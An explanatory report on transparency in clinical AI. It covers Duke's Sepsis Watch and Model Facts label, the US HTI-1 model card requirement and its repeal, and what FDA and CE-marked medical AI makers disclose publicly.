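Sepsis Watch shares a weakness with Epic's first model. Its inputs include antibiotics and lactate tests, which doctors may have ordered because they already suspected sepsis. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, the study that validated the Duke model, uses a definition of sepsis that requires a blood culture order, which excludes patients whom no doctor suspected of infection. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues do not report how accurate the model is before clinicians begin to act.

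### From an alert to treatment

Sepsis Watch went live on 5 November 2018. Its alerts go to a rapid response nurse, a critical care nurse who helps with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. The nurse carries a tablet that shows high-risk patients on red cards and patients who already meet the definition of sepsis on black ones. On an average day during the silent trial, about 7 patients were at high risk and 14 met the definition.

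For each of these patients, the nurse phones the emergency doctor in charge, who decides whether to treat for sepsis. If the doctor confirms sepsis, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list that tracks the three-hour and six-hour bundles. If an ordered antibiotic has not been given, the nurse calls the patient's bedside nurse. This arrangement keeps emergency staff from getting constant automatic alerts, but it depends on a nurse having time to make the calls.

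A committee of doctors, nurses and administrators oversaw the system and approved changes to it. Staff could comment through a two-minute survey on the tablet, at meetings or by email. Some of their feedback led to changes. At first, the rapid response nurses called a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on, but the team found it worked better to call the bedside nurse directly. In January 2019, after seeing nurses supplement the tablet with a paper form, the developers allowed longer comments and added a mark for treatments that doctors had ordered but nobody had yet given.

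These changes are small, but the article reports the problem, the response and who approved it, details an outsider would need to trace a decision.

The committee's weekly reports covered how many patients appeared on the lists, how long they waited and whether they received each part of the bundle. The published list of measures does not include missed cases, false alarms or comparisons between groups of patients. The developers monitored the model's inputs and outputs daily, which could reveal data drift but not whether the predictions were right. Duke invited two social science institutes to study how the system affected staff, partly out of concern about bias, but Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues give no accuracy figures by race or sex. About 40% of the adults in Duke's emergency department were Black, so the team had enough patients to check accuracy by race.

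### The Model Facts label

The idea for a label came from another Duke model, which predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. The team meant the model to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. During one discussion, someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) explains the danger with a well-known case. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care and treated them aggressively, which made them less likely to die, so a model learned to rate them as lower risk. If doctors had used its predictions to decide who needed treatment, they might have denied these patients the care that kept them alive.

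The Duke team responded with a one-page "Model Facts" label, modelled on food and drug labels. It has seven main sections and is meant for clinicians who have to act on a prediction.

| Section | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Model name, locale and version | Which model the label describes, and where it is in use |
| Summary | A short description of the model |
| Mechanism of risk score calculation | How the model produces its score |
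| Validation and performance | Test results, including results from local patients, with links to the studies |
| Uses and directions | The patients and decisions the model is for |
| Warnings | When and how not to use it |
| Other information | Links to further details |

The sample label, for a sepsis model, warns clinicians not to use the model outside the settings where it has been tested, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. It also warns against using the model to assign treatment automatically. Sendak, Gao and colleagues note that articles about models rarely include sections on use and warnings.

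They also require a new label for every place that adopts the model, which could have helped at Michigan. Epic's customers already had an information sheet, but its AUC came from other hospitals. A local label would have shown the AUC at Michigan, 0.63, although someone would first have had to do the same test as Wong, Otles and colleagues.

Like a model card, the label has no section for the reasons behind the alert threshold or the options the team rejected. Sendak, Gao and colleagues also say that the design needs rigorous testing, and they leave open whether clinicians should find the label in the patient record, in an app or in an online registry. Duke has nevertheless made such sheets part of its machine learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. Duke published the format in March 2020, well before a US rule, since repealed, required health record software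 companies to disclose similar information.

### Whether patients fared better

The main outcome in Duke's planned evaluation was whether patients received the bundle, with deaths as a secondary outcome. In the six months of baseline records, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department got antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review, mistakenly presents some of the baseline figures as improvements.

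The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which led the project, says that Duke has doubled its compliance with Medicare's three-hour bundle since the launch. The institute must be using a stricter measure than the one that produced the 51% figure, because doubling 51% would exceed 100%.

Sepsis Watch probably contributed to such a large improvement, though not necessarily through its predictions. Under the system, a nurse also tracked unfinished treatments and followed them up, which could raise compliance even without the predictions. Duke compared patients before and after the launch, so other efforts to improve sepsis care could have contributed too. The team had considered a randomised trial but worried that what the nurses learned would affect the care of the comparison group.

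It is also uncertain how much completing the bundle helps patients. CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths* reports that there is limited evidence it improves survival, and that critics fear the measure encourages antibiotic overuse.

The evidence for Epic's model is no stronger. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that it improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alerts began. However, the study identified patients from billing codes, and staff paying more attention to sepsis may have diagnosed more of the mild cases. That would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

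### Who could see the evidence, and when

Epic's customers could read its accuracy figures while using the model, but the public didn't learn how it performed at Michigan until 2021, about three years after its release. The researchers could test it because the hospital's own records held the scores and the patients' outcomes. Many hospitals have the same data but nobody to analyse it. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists for such work, according to Fierce Healthcare. The need is greater now that Epic trains the second version on each hospital's data, because a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence of how the model performs at another.

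At Duke, some of the nurses and doctors who would use Sepsis Watch saw it being developed and could object before it was used on patients. Everyone else had to wait for a detailed account until July 2020, 20 months after the launch. Even with hospital staff, the team was not fully open. It called Sepsis Watch a "tool" and did not use the term "artificial intelligence" in any communication or presentation about it. This may have helped staff judge the system by its usefulness, but it also withheld information they might have wanted.

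People at Duke built the system, used it and did much of the evaluation. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on new patients at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a separate community health system, but at least five of them had also co-written Duke's 2020 account.

Few hospitals could repeat the whole project. Duke estimates that its staff spent about 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch, roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the many students and trainees who helped. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that places without Duke's technical and clinical expertise may face higher costs. A smaller hospital could adopt the finished model, but it would still need nurses to answer the alerts and someone to test the predictions on its own patients.

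## The US rule that required AI model cards, and its repeal

Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health record software in the United States have had to give customers a model card for every predictive tool they supply with it. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Until then, Epic cannot choose how much to tell hospitals about its sepsis score, and a large part of the market must provide something like Duke's voluntary Model Facts label.

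The requirement came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a part of HHS that runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing records electronically. According to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*, 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software. By adding a condition to certification, ONC could reach almost every hospital without regulating AI companies directly.

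ONC finalised the rule, known as HTI-1, in December 2023 and published it the next month as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024). ONC presented the section on AI as "health equity by design", meaning that developers should consider equity from the start of a project and throughout it. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association.

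### Which tools needed a card

HTI-1 covers software that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The invented kidney score qualifies because its weights come from patient records, even though the score is a simple sum. A reminder written by doctors from a clinical guideline does not qualify. For such reminders, developers had to complete a shorter list, which included the source of the guideline, who paid for the tool and whether it used demographic data.

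The law firm Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the developer had to provide this information only for tools it supplied as part of its certified software. Suppose three hospitals each use a score that predicts which patients will return within a month of going home. The first hospital's score came with its record software, so the software company had to provide a model card. The second bought its score from a start-up and connected it to the same software. The third built its own, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch. The record software had to give the second and third hospitals somewhere to enter the same information, but the start-up did not have to supply it because it held no certification.

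A hospital could therefore have a full card for one tool and an empty form for another that affected the same patients. The start-up's customer would be in a similar position to the AstraZeneca employee who could not find out what data a supplier had used.

### The 31 attributes

HTI-1 required a card to cover 31 "source attributes" in nine groups, from the tool's output to its schedule of updates. About 16 of them mainly serve transparency, six serve accountability and nine serve fairness, though several could fit under more than one principle. The table fills in all 31 for an invented readmission score.

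| Principle | What the developer had to describe | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The output and its type | A prediction: the chance, from 0 to 100%, of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days |
| Transparency | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | Helps discharge nurses choose which adults to phone in the first week; the nurse decides |
| Transparency | Uses to avoid, and known risks and limits | Not for children or maternity patients, or for deciding when to discharge someone; less reliable for patients with no earlier visits |
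| Transparency | Who was in the training data, and how relevant they are to the place of use | Adults discharged from 12 city hospitals between 2018 and 2022; no rural hospitals |
| Transparency | Accuracy on data from the same source | AUC 0.74 |
| Transparency | Where and how anyone tested it elsewhere, and its accuracy there | Past records from three hospitals in another state; AUC 0.69 |
| Transparency | Accuracy on the customer's own patients | Not available |
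| Transparency | Studies of its effect on outcomes | Not available |
| Accountability | The developer, with contact details, and who funded the work | The software company, from its own revenue |
| Accountability | Who carried out the external test | The company's own data scientists |
| Accountability | How often the developer checks accuracy, updates the tool and corrects problems | Checks yearly, retrains every two years, corrects serious problems within 90 days |
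| Fairness | Demographic, social and health-status information used as inputs | Age and sex; not race or language |
| Fairness | Demographic make-up of the training and external test data | 9% of training patients needed an interpreter; the external data did not record this |
| Fairness | Steps taken to make the output fair and to reduce bias | Left out race; compared sensitivity by race and sex |
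| Fairness | Fairness results on data from the same source and from elsewhere | Catches 70% of readmissions among White patients and 62% among Black patients; no external result |
| Fairness | How often the developer checks fairness, and results on the customer's own patients | Checks yearly; no local result |

This information would be much more useful to someone deciding whether to switch the score on than to a nurse with 15 patients to discharge, who would find little to help with the next phone call. The score performs worse outside the hospitals it was trained on, where only the developer has tested it. It misses a larger share of the Black patients who return to hospital than of the White patients who do. The training data included no rural hospitals, and nobody has shown that using the score keeps patients out of hospital.

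HTI-1 allowed developers to mark some attributes as unavailable, including external tests and results on the customer's own patients. This was probably necessary, because ONC could hardly demand results from a study that nobody had done. But a company could then meet the requirement with a card that didn't show how well the model worked on the customer's patients, which is the information Michigan needed about Epic's sepsis model.

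The rule also let developers choose their own measure of fairness. A card for the care-management algorithm would have listed predicted cost as its output, which might have led a careful reader to ask whether cost was a good substitute for need. But in the entry on fairness, the developer could truthfully have written that the model did not use race and predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients.

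Like the Model Facts label, the card has no place for the reasons behind the design, such as why the developer chose 30 days instead of 90 or which other targets the team considered.

A second duty, to manage risks, affected development more directly. For each predictive tool it supplied, a company had to analyse risks such as inaccuracy, unfairness and harm to patients, take steps to reduce them, and set rules for how it acquired and used data. To comply, the company supplying the readmission score would need a reason for accepting the gap between Black and White patients, or a plan for narrowing it.

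### Who could read the cards

The cards were for selected users at customer organizations, such as doctors, nurses or members of an AI committee. HIMSS describes the information as written in plain language and available to users on the screen itself, through further clicks or through a link. Patients had no right to see a card, and a researcher who wanted to compare two companies' cards would have needed help from those companies' customers.

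ONC required companies to publish a summary of their risk management practices. Outsiders could learn from it that a company had a procedure for finding bias, but not what the procedure had found in a particular score.

The quality of the cards is hard to judge because most were private. A certificate shows that the software can display the attributes, but a company could still fill a field with a vague entry such as "we took steps to reduce bias". Companies also wrote their own cards, so they could include false claims unless somebody checked them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, notes that Texas reached a settlement in 2024 with a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products, though this was before the cards became compulsory.

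### From the proposal to the final rule

In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), published on 29 December 2025, HHS proposed to end both duties. The cards had been compulsory for less than a year. The proposal, known as HTI-5, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one on decision support. According to Healthcare Dive, the agency considered these requirements already well established in the market, duplicated elsewhere or too burdensome for health IT companies.

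Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. The American Hospital Association, which represents the organisations the cards were meant to help, supported removing duplicate criteria but opposed dropping the cards, TechTarget reports. Bonta sent a nine-page letter for the California Department of Justice (2026) solely about the cards.

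ONC released the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that it was much narrower than the proposal. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removed 14 criteria and revised seven. HHS had wanted to remove 34 criteria, so 20 of them survived, but the model card requirement did not.

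HHS had also proposed to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, and the hospital association objected to that too. ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements in the final rule, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Objections could evidently change the rule, so ONC's decision on the model cards was deliberate.

Pennic also writes that developers will no longer have to review and update their risk management practices to keep their certificates, and that federal certification will no longer cover whether they watch for data drift. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make health record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms. It said that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but did not mention the cards.

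### Whether anyone used the cards

The agency's most damaging argument was that clinicians made little use of the cards. Bonta's letter quotes the proposal as saying that most clinical users "lack the time or technical background" to engage with the information. HHS added that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a single attribute. It also said that no published research showed the cards had helped healthcare organisations evaluate AI or use it effectively.

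According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC kept to this argument in the final rule, saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. This is easy to believe, because a doctor who sees a sepsis alert needs to examine the patient, and the alert's AUC in another state doesn't help with that.

Some commenters replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, not clinicians on the ward. Those teams decide whether to use a tool and later judge whether it works as promised. The card's contents fit this view of who reads it better than the agency's. Most of the readmission score's entries would matter when a hospital was choosing a cut-off or renewing a contract, and few would matter at the bedside.

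The number of times people open model cards could badly understate the cards' value. If six members of a hospital committee each read a card once and then ask the company to test the score on patients who need interpreters, the software's log would show only six openings in a year, but their request could affect every patient the hospital discharges afterwards.

But the agency's remark about evidence had included administrators, and the reply shows only that committees could have used the cards. Bonta was well placed to find an example of their use. His office began asking California hospitals about bias in their software in August 2022, and he writes that providers have told the office they value clear and complete information from vendors. Yet his letter does not describe a hospital that rejected a tool, changed a threshold or questioned a vendor because of something on a card.

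Many of the hospitals told Bonta's office that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. The hospitals generally could not see how vendors had built their models, and said that important details were often proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this made the results fairer. These answers show that hospitals lacked the kind of information a model card contains. However, the inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory, and Bonta does not date the answers, so the answers cannot show whether the cards helped.

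Bonta also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. Of more than 150 members who replied in March 2025, about 90% rated transparency in AI as important. People who join such a coalition are likely to say so, and saying so commits them to nothing. CHAI's introduction of its own model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, is a better sign of demand, because organisations do not usually take on paperwork they consider worthless. But a supporter of repeal could reasonably answer that if hospitals want cards enough to adopt them voluntarily, the government does not need to require them.

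So neither side had good evidence on whether the cards were used, and a year was a short time to collect it. HTI-1 also required developers to report how customers use certified software, starting with the exchange of records. ONC could have later extended that reporting to cover how many customers had opened a card, and surveyed hospital committees about what they did next. Without such data, the lack of public evidence that anyone reads the cards is weak evidence that nobody does, because only customers can see them.

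It has no bearing on the risk management duty. If a company finds in its own analysis that its readmission score misses too many Black patients, and corrects the score, patients benefit even if no customer ever opens the card. The agency has to rely on its other arguments to justify ending that duty.

### Cost, competition and other regulators

HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. According to Pennic, this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% a year. The figure covers every change in the rule, including the 14 deleted criteria, so it does not show how much the cards and risk management cost.

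It also leaves open how much of the work will move elsewhere. If 500 hospitals used the readmission score and each spent ten hours obtaining and checking information that used to come on the card, they would spend 5,000 hours in total, and the developer would have to answer 500 sets of questions instead of writing one document. If most hospitals never ask, most of that work won't be done, but those hospitals won't have the information.

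The agency told the public that the burden was discouraging investment and that lighter rules would promote innovation. ONC adds that developers will have more time for what doctors and hospitals need, and that easier certification will bring more competitors into the market. A small company might well struggle to write 31 descriptions and keep them up to date. Bonta replies that information about test results helps good products spread, because hospitals are more willing to adopt a tool they trust. Both effects are plausible and could occur together, since cards might keep a few small companies out while helping hospitals choose among the rest.

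Certified developers complained more specifically that other technology companies could sell similar AI without a card. This would have given the start-up in the earlier example an unfair advantage over the record company. Bonta calls dropping the requirement for this reason a "lowest common denominator" approach, and argues that ONC's standards influence the whole industry because almost every hospital uses certified software. He is right that the gap could be a reason to extend the requirement instead of abolishing it. However, ONC could not have done so through its certification programme, which applied only to companies that sought a certificate.

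The last argument was that other regulators already deal with the safety of algorithms. *Nonalgorithmic* reports that ONC pointed to the FDA, which reviews medical devices, and to the federal nondiscrimination rule. But many of the decision support tools in record software fall outside the FDA's device review, so only the nondiscrimination rule, of the two, applies to them.

The nondiscrimination rule does not set a standard for accuracy. If the readmission score predicted no better than chance for every group of patients, a hospital could use it without breaking the rule, and the FDA might never examine it. The model card also listed the inputs, such as race, sex and age, that the rule requires hospitals to look for. Bonta therefore argues that repealing the card requirement makes the nondiscrimination rule harder to follow, which is a strong answer to the claim that the two rules overlapped.

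The agency had a fair case for simplifying what clinicians see, but little basis for assuming that information they had no interest in was also useless to a purchasing committee. Its case against the risk management requirement was the weakest, because that duty did not depend on anyone reading the model cards and neither of the other regulators covers all the same tools.

### Asking for the card in a contract

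After 28 December, hospitals can still ask for everything that HTI-1 required. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update, because a card can quickly go out of date. For example, if the company retrains the readmission score, an AUC from the previous version no longer describes the product in use.

A contract can go further than the rule did. The hospital could require an external test run by someone other than the company, whereas HTI-1 would have let the company answer "not available". It could ask for the reasons behind the 30-day target, notice when accuracy falls, and the right to stop paying if the company does not correct a problem. The hospital could also apply the same terms to the start-up's score as to the record company's, which would close the gap in the federal rule there.

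But information disclosed under a private contract reaches only the hospital that signed it. HTI-1 required companies to give every customer the same list of attributes and to publish a summary of how they managed risks. Under separate contracts, one hospital may know that a score works poorly for patients who need interpreters, while another hospital using the same score does not know this.

Hospitals also need more than the information vendors provide. FAIR-AI, a framework published in 2025, sets out how a health system can review AI tools for itself. Its developers drew on the research literature, interviews and a design workshop. A short set of screening questions identifies low-risk tools, so reviewers can reserve fuller assessment for the others. The framework also calls for monitoring once a tool is in use.

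A tool that predicts how many bandages a ward will need might pass the quick screen. The readmission score should not, because it affects which patients get a call from a nurse. For the fuller review, the committee would compare the vendor's information with results from the hospital's own patients. For example, the hospital might run the score on last year's discharges, without showing it to staff, and find that it flags 330 (55%) of the 600 patients who came back within 30 days. Among the 60 of those patients who needed an interpreter, it might flag 21 (35%). The committee could then lower the cut-off, phone everyone who needs an interpreter whatever their score, or decide not to use the tool. Writing down what it chose and why would give it a better record of the decision than the card would have.

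Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to keep records afterwards, including the alerts that staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. These records would show whether nurses had stopped trusting the readmission score, which a vendor could not learn from its own test data.

This kind of review suits a health system that already has analysts, as Michigan and Duke do. A 40-bed rural hospital may have one person managing all its software. The hospital could count how many readmitted patients the score had flagged, but 20 readmissions among patients who needed an interpreter would be too few to show whether the score worked poorly for them. Even with a framework that lists what to check, a hospital that size may not have enough staff or patients to do the checks.

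Small customers also have less power to negotiate. A national hospital chain can threaten to buy elsewhere, but a practice with two doctors will probably have to accept the standard contract. A practice that small is the agency's best example of a customer with no time to read a model card, but it is also among the least able to get the information any other way.

Smaller customers could still benefit from the demands of larger ones. Once a vendor has written a model card for Kaiser Permanente, it can send the same card to a rural hospital at almost no cost, although from 28 December it will be able to refuse.

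## What makers of approved medical AI tell the public

The US model cards for health record software went only to customers. A company whose AI counts as a medical device must satisfy a regulator or certifier before selling the product, and some of the evidence it submits may become public.

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries up to June 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The FDA added 335 entries in 2025, up from 18 in 2016. New versions of a product often get their own entries, so the list covers roughly 1,195 distinct devices.

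### From the technical file to the public record

In the United States, a company that has built software to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays would probably apply for 510(k) clearance, the route used for 96.2% of the entries on the list. The company must show that its software is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The predicate need not contain AI, but it must have the same intended use, and the new software must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

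A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate takes the De Novo route, which accounts for 40 entries. Each De Novo decision creates a category that later products can use for 510(k) applications. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to supply evidence of safety and effectiveness. Only 21 entries took that route.

Equivalence is a modest standard because a company can meet it without showing that patients do better when doctors use the product. The title of a 2026 paper by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues suggests how rarely anyone has shown that: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

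The public gets a manufacturer's summary of the device's intended use and the evidence that it works, while FDA reviewers read the full application, which contains far more. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, recommends that the application cover every stage of development, from risk assessment to monitoring, and describe the device, its screens, its labelling and its cybersecurity.

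The FDA compiles its list of AI devices mainly by searching these summaries and device classifications for terms related to AI, and acknowledges that the list is incomplete. A scanner could therefore be missing if its maker never mentions the AI inside it.

In the European Union, the same company would compile its technical documentation for a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to certify devices. Many notified bodies are private companies. If the product passes, the company can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU.

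Much less of this file becomes public. According to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class (class III), which leaves out most medical AI. Manufacturers of other devices must still give users instructions and relevant safety information. The EU's public device database, EUDAMED, identifies a product as software without specifying whether it uses AI.

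Researchers who compare European products therefore depend on the companies' cooperation. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* had to rely on vendors' own reports and public documents, and recommended the FDA's database as a model of greater openness.

### Fourteen European products

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues measured how much an outsider could learn about 14 CE-marked radiology products from 13 companies. All were in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk class for software that can influence decisions with serious consequences for a patient's health. In January 2023, the researchers searched company websites, EUDAMED (which listed only four of the products), an independent catalogue of radiology AI, and open-access articles with at least one author from the company.

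They then tried to answer 55 questions about each product using the public information. A full answer earned one point, a partial answer half a point and no answer zero. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%.

Vara, a German product that picks out normal mammograms in breast cancer screening, had the highest score, 33.5 points. The table shows what the researchers found about Vara on eight subjects, and how many of the 14 products had at least some information on each.

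| Subject | What the public could learn about Vara | Products with some information |
|---|---|---|
| The images it takes and the result it gives | Fully described | 14 |
| Demographic and clinical make-up of the training data | Available | 3 |
| How people labelled the training images | Available | 3 |
| Overall performance | Published | 10 |
| Performance in different groups of patients | Results by breast density, but not by ethnicity | 5 |
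| Limits on where or for whom to use it | Older women may have been underrepresented | 7 |
| Possible harm from a wrong result | Nothing | 1 |
| Monitoring for bias after release | Nothing | 0 |

Vara was the most open product in the sample. It earned full points for describing its images and results, half a point for its incomplete comparison of patient groups, and none for the last two subjects. Even so, its makers had not warned that nobody had tested the software outside Germany.

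Public information about training data was one of the largest gaps. Seven of the 14 companies' products had none, and only five had information on where the company had collected the data. Two had information on the make of scanner but not the model. Without such details, a hospital cannot tell whether its own patients and equipment resemble the ones the training data came from.

Validation results were easier to find, but Fehr and colleagues found them only for products with scientific articles. The four products without articles scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. The problem may be worse in the wider market, since *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites an earlier study in which only 36 of 100 CE-marked AI products had peer-reviewed performance data.

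The scores are rough because one researcher assigned them all and spent no more than ten minutes on each company's website. Studies without a company author earned no credit, which excluded the independent tests that a careful buyer would trust most. Because the scores measured whether information was available, a company could earn full points for a badly designed test by describing it fully. Fehr and colleagues left out accountability, and the topics they list do not include the reasons for design decisions.

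### A thousand American summaries

A much larger study is possible in the United States, where nearly every device has a public summary. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) collected 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025. They searched them for words such as "bias" and "traceability", then read the passages to check for real evidence. A summary could get a positive score on each of six principles. Separate results for men and women, for example, would count as evidence of fairness, but a passing mention of fairness would not.

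The researchers excluded 586 summaries because they found no relevant evidence in them, and calculated their published percentages from the other 519. The last column of the table shows the percentages recalculated for all 1,105 summaries.

| Principle | Examples of evidence that counted | Summaries with evidence | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tests with noisy or missing data | 299 | 57.6% | 27% |
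| Universality | Tests at several hospitals or on outside data | 174 | 33.5% | 16% |
| Usability | Tests with users, feedback from clinicians | 136 | 26.2% | 12% |
| Fairness | Results for subgroups, steps to reduce bias | 130 | 25.0% | 12% |
| Traceability | Origin of the data and model, audit logs | 43 | 8.3% | 4% |
| Explainability | Highlighted regions on an image | 18 | 3.5% | 2% |

On average, the 519 summaries had evidence for about 1.5 of the six principles, and no summary had evidence for all six. Salih and colleagues report that 128 of them, nearly a quarter, had evidence for none. The 586 summaries they excluded also had none, which brings the total to 714 of 1,105, or 65%, so the published percentages make the companies look considerably more open than they were.

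Patients' demographics were often missing too. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 FDA-cleared devices, in which only 3.6% of validation datasets came with the patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% of reports lacked their age. Most of these documents therefore don't give enough information to repeat the kind of comparison that exposed the US care-management algorithm.

The low figure for traceability matters most for transparency of development. Much of the evidence that counted was a reference to version control, technical records or a traceability matrix, a table that links each software requirement to the test that checked it. The public can learn from such a reference that the company has a record, but can't see the record itself.

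### Whether FDA guidance made companies more open

The FDA has encouraged disclosure for several years. In 2021 it published principles of good machine learning practice with the Canadian and British regulators, and in June 2024 the three issued guiding principles on transparency. In *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says companies should pursue transparency throughout a product's life, with its users' needs in mind.

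Among the 519 summaries, the share with evidence of fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, probably because of growing attention to bias. But the share with evidence of usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2% over the same period, and the share with evidence of explainability never rose above 5.5%. The odds that a summary covered at least three principles hardly changed from year to year.

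The study cannot isolate the effect of the 2024 principles, because reporting on fairness had started to rise before they appeared and many companies that got clearance in 2025 must have designed their tests earlier. The study does show that several years of encouragement did not lead to broader disclosure.

The January 2025 draft is more practical. It has a section on the public summary, and its appendices include an example model card and an example 510(k) summary that contains a model card. If companies followed the example, anyone could read the kind of information that the health record rule gave only to customers. However, the draft is not binding, and the FDA explains that "should" in it means recommended, not required. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* points out that the agency calls transparency and explainability "important factors" without making them mandatory.

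Alshahrani still described the document as a draft in November 2026. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of guidance, which has lower priority than the A-list. AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### A missing statement or missing work

If the collapsed-lung company publishes a summary with good overall results but no separate figures for women, readers can't tell from it whether the company tested the software on women and found nothing wrong, found a weakness and discussed it with the FDA, or never checked.

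Salih and colleagues accept that a gap in a summary does not prove that the company failed to do the work. Similarly, Fehr and colleagues note that makers of the European products may have told certifiers and customers much more than they told the public.

Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter, researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, think companies often test medical AI more rigorously than their public summaries suggest. Carey reports in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* that they argue people confuse a test's rigour with its transparency. In their experience, the FDA expects companies to test a product on patients who resemble its intended users, at several clinical sites whose data were not used to train it. They suspect that nearly all AI products that take measurements from scans were tested on clinical data, even where the summary does not mention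 it.

Diab and Lotter have helped develop FDA-cleared devices, so they know the process firsthand but also have some interest in defending it. The preprint *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* makes the same distinction and relies partly on "unwritten rules" that its authors learned while developing such devices. Outsiders can hardly check whether a company followed an unwritten rule in an unpublished test.

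*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024, which found that 24% had not been through a clinical performance study. The makers of those devices cannot say that the evidence exists but is private.

A hospital can ask the company about a gap in its published information. If results for women are missing, for example, a company that has them can send them the same day, and a refusal or long delay would also be informative. Patients lack that leverage, and researchers who compare hundreds of products cannot realistically write to every manufacturer and expect an answer.

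According to Lotter, companies also disclose less about their data when they modify a device and apply for clearance again. A hospital that buys the fourth version may have to look up the first version's summary to learn how the device was tested, and the model may have changed since then.

### Why companies withhold information

Companies most often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. A competitor could benefit from a company's code or labelled images, but it is much harder to see how it would benefit from learning that 52% of the training patients were women, or that the images came from three German hospitals. The makers of Vara and Annalise, the two highest-scoring products in the European study, published details of this kind and still had products on the market.

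Fehr and colleagues also argue that researchers and auditors need access to the training data itself to look for bias. The secrecy objection to sharing the data is stronger, and patient privacy is another obstacle. A regulator could require the descriptions without settling the dispute over access.

The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why FDA Must Increase Transparency of Medical Devices Powered by Artificial Intelligence* describes a model for reading X-rays that based its predictions partly on the type of machine that had taken the image. Pew argues that someone might have corrected this flaw sooner if the model's logic had been more open. A company could also have exposed the flaw without revealing any code, by publishing separate results for each type of machine.

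Some companies cannot disclose information because they do not have it. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, an earlier trial of Fehr and colleagues' method on three medical AI tools, found that the main obstacles were business constraints and limited information about datasets from elsewhere. The AstraZeneca employee who could not find out how a supplier had trained its software had the same difficulty. A rule about public summaries would give companies a reason to ask for such information before they build a product on someone else's data, though it would not recover what is already missing.

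FDA staff acknowledge in *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* that much of the device information on the agency's website is written by or for manufacturers. They suggest adding graphics and plain-language summaries for other readers. These would help patients, but a summary won't describe the training data if the original document leaves it out.

Fehr and colleagues suspect that the gaps exist mainly because ethical guidelines are voluntary. The pattern of disclosure supports this explanation. Companies consistently described what their products do, which they need to do anyway to sell them, but none described how it would watch for bias. Companies may also reasonably fear that publishing their weaknesses would lose them sales to competitors that don't, and requiring every company to disclose would remove that disadvantage.

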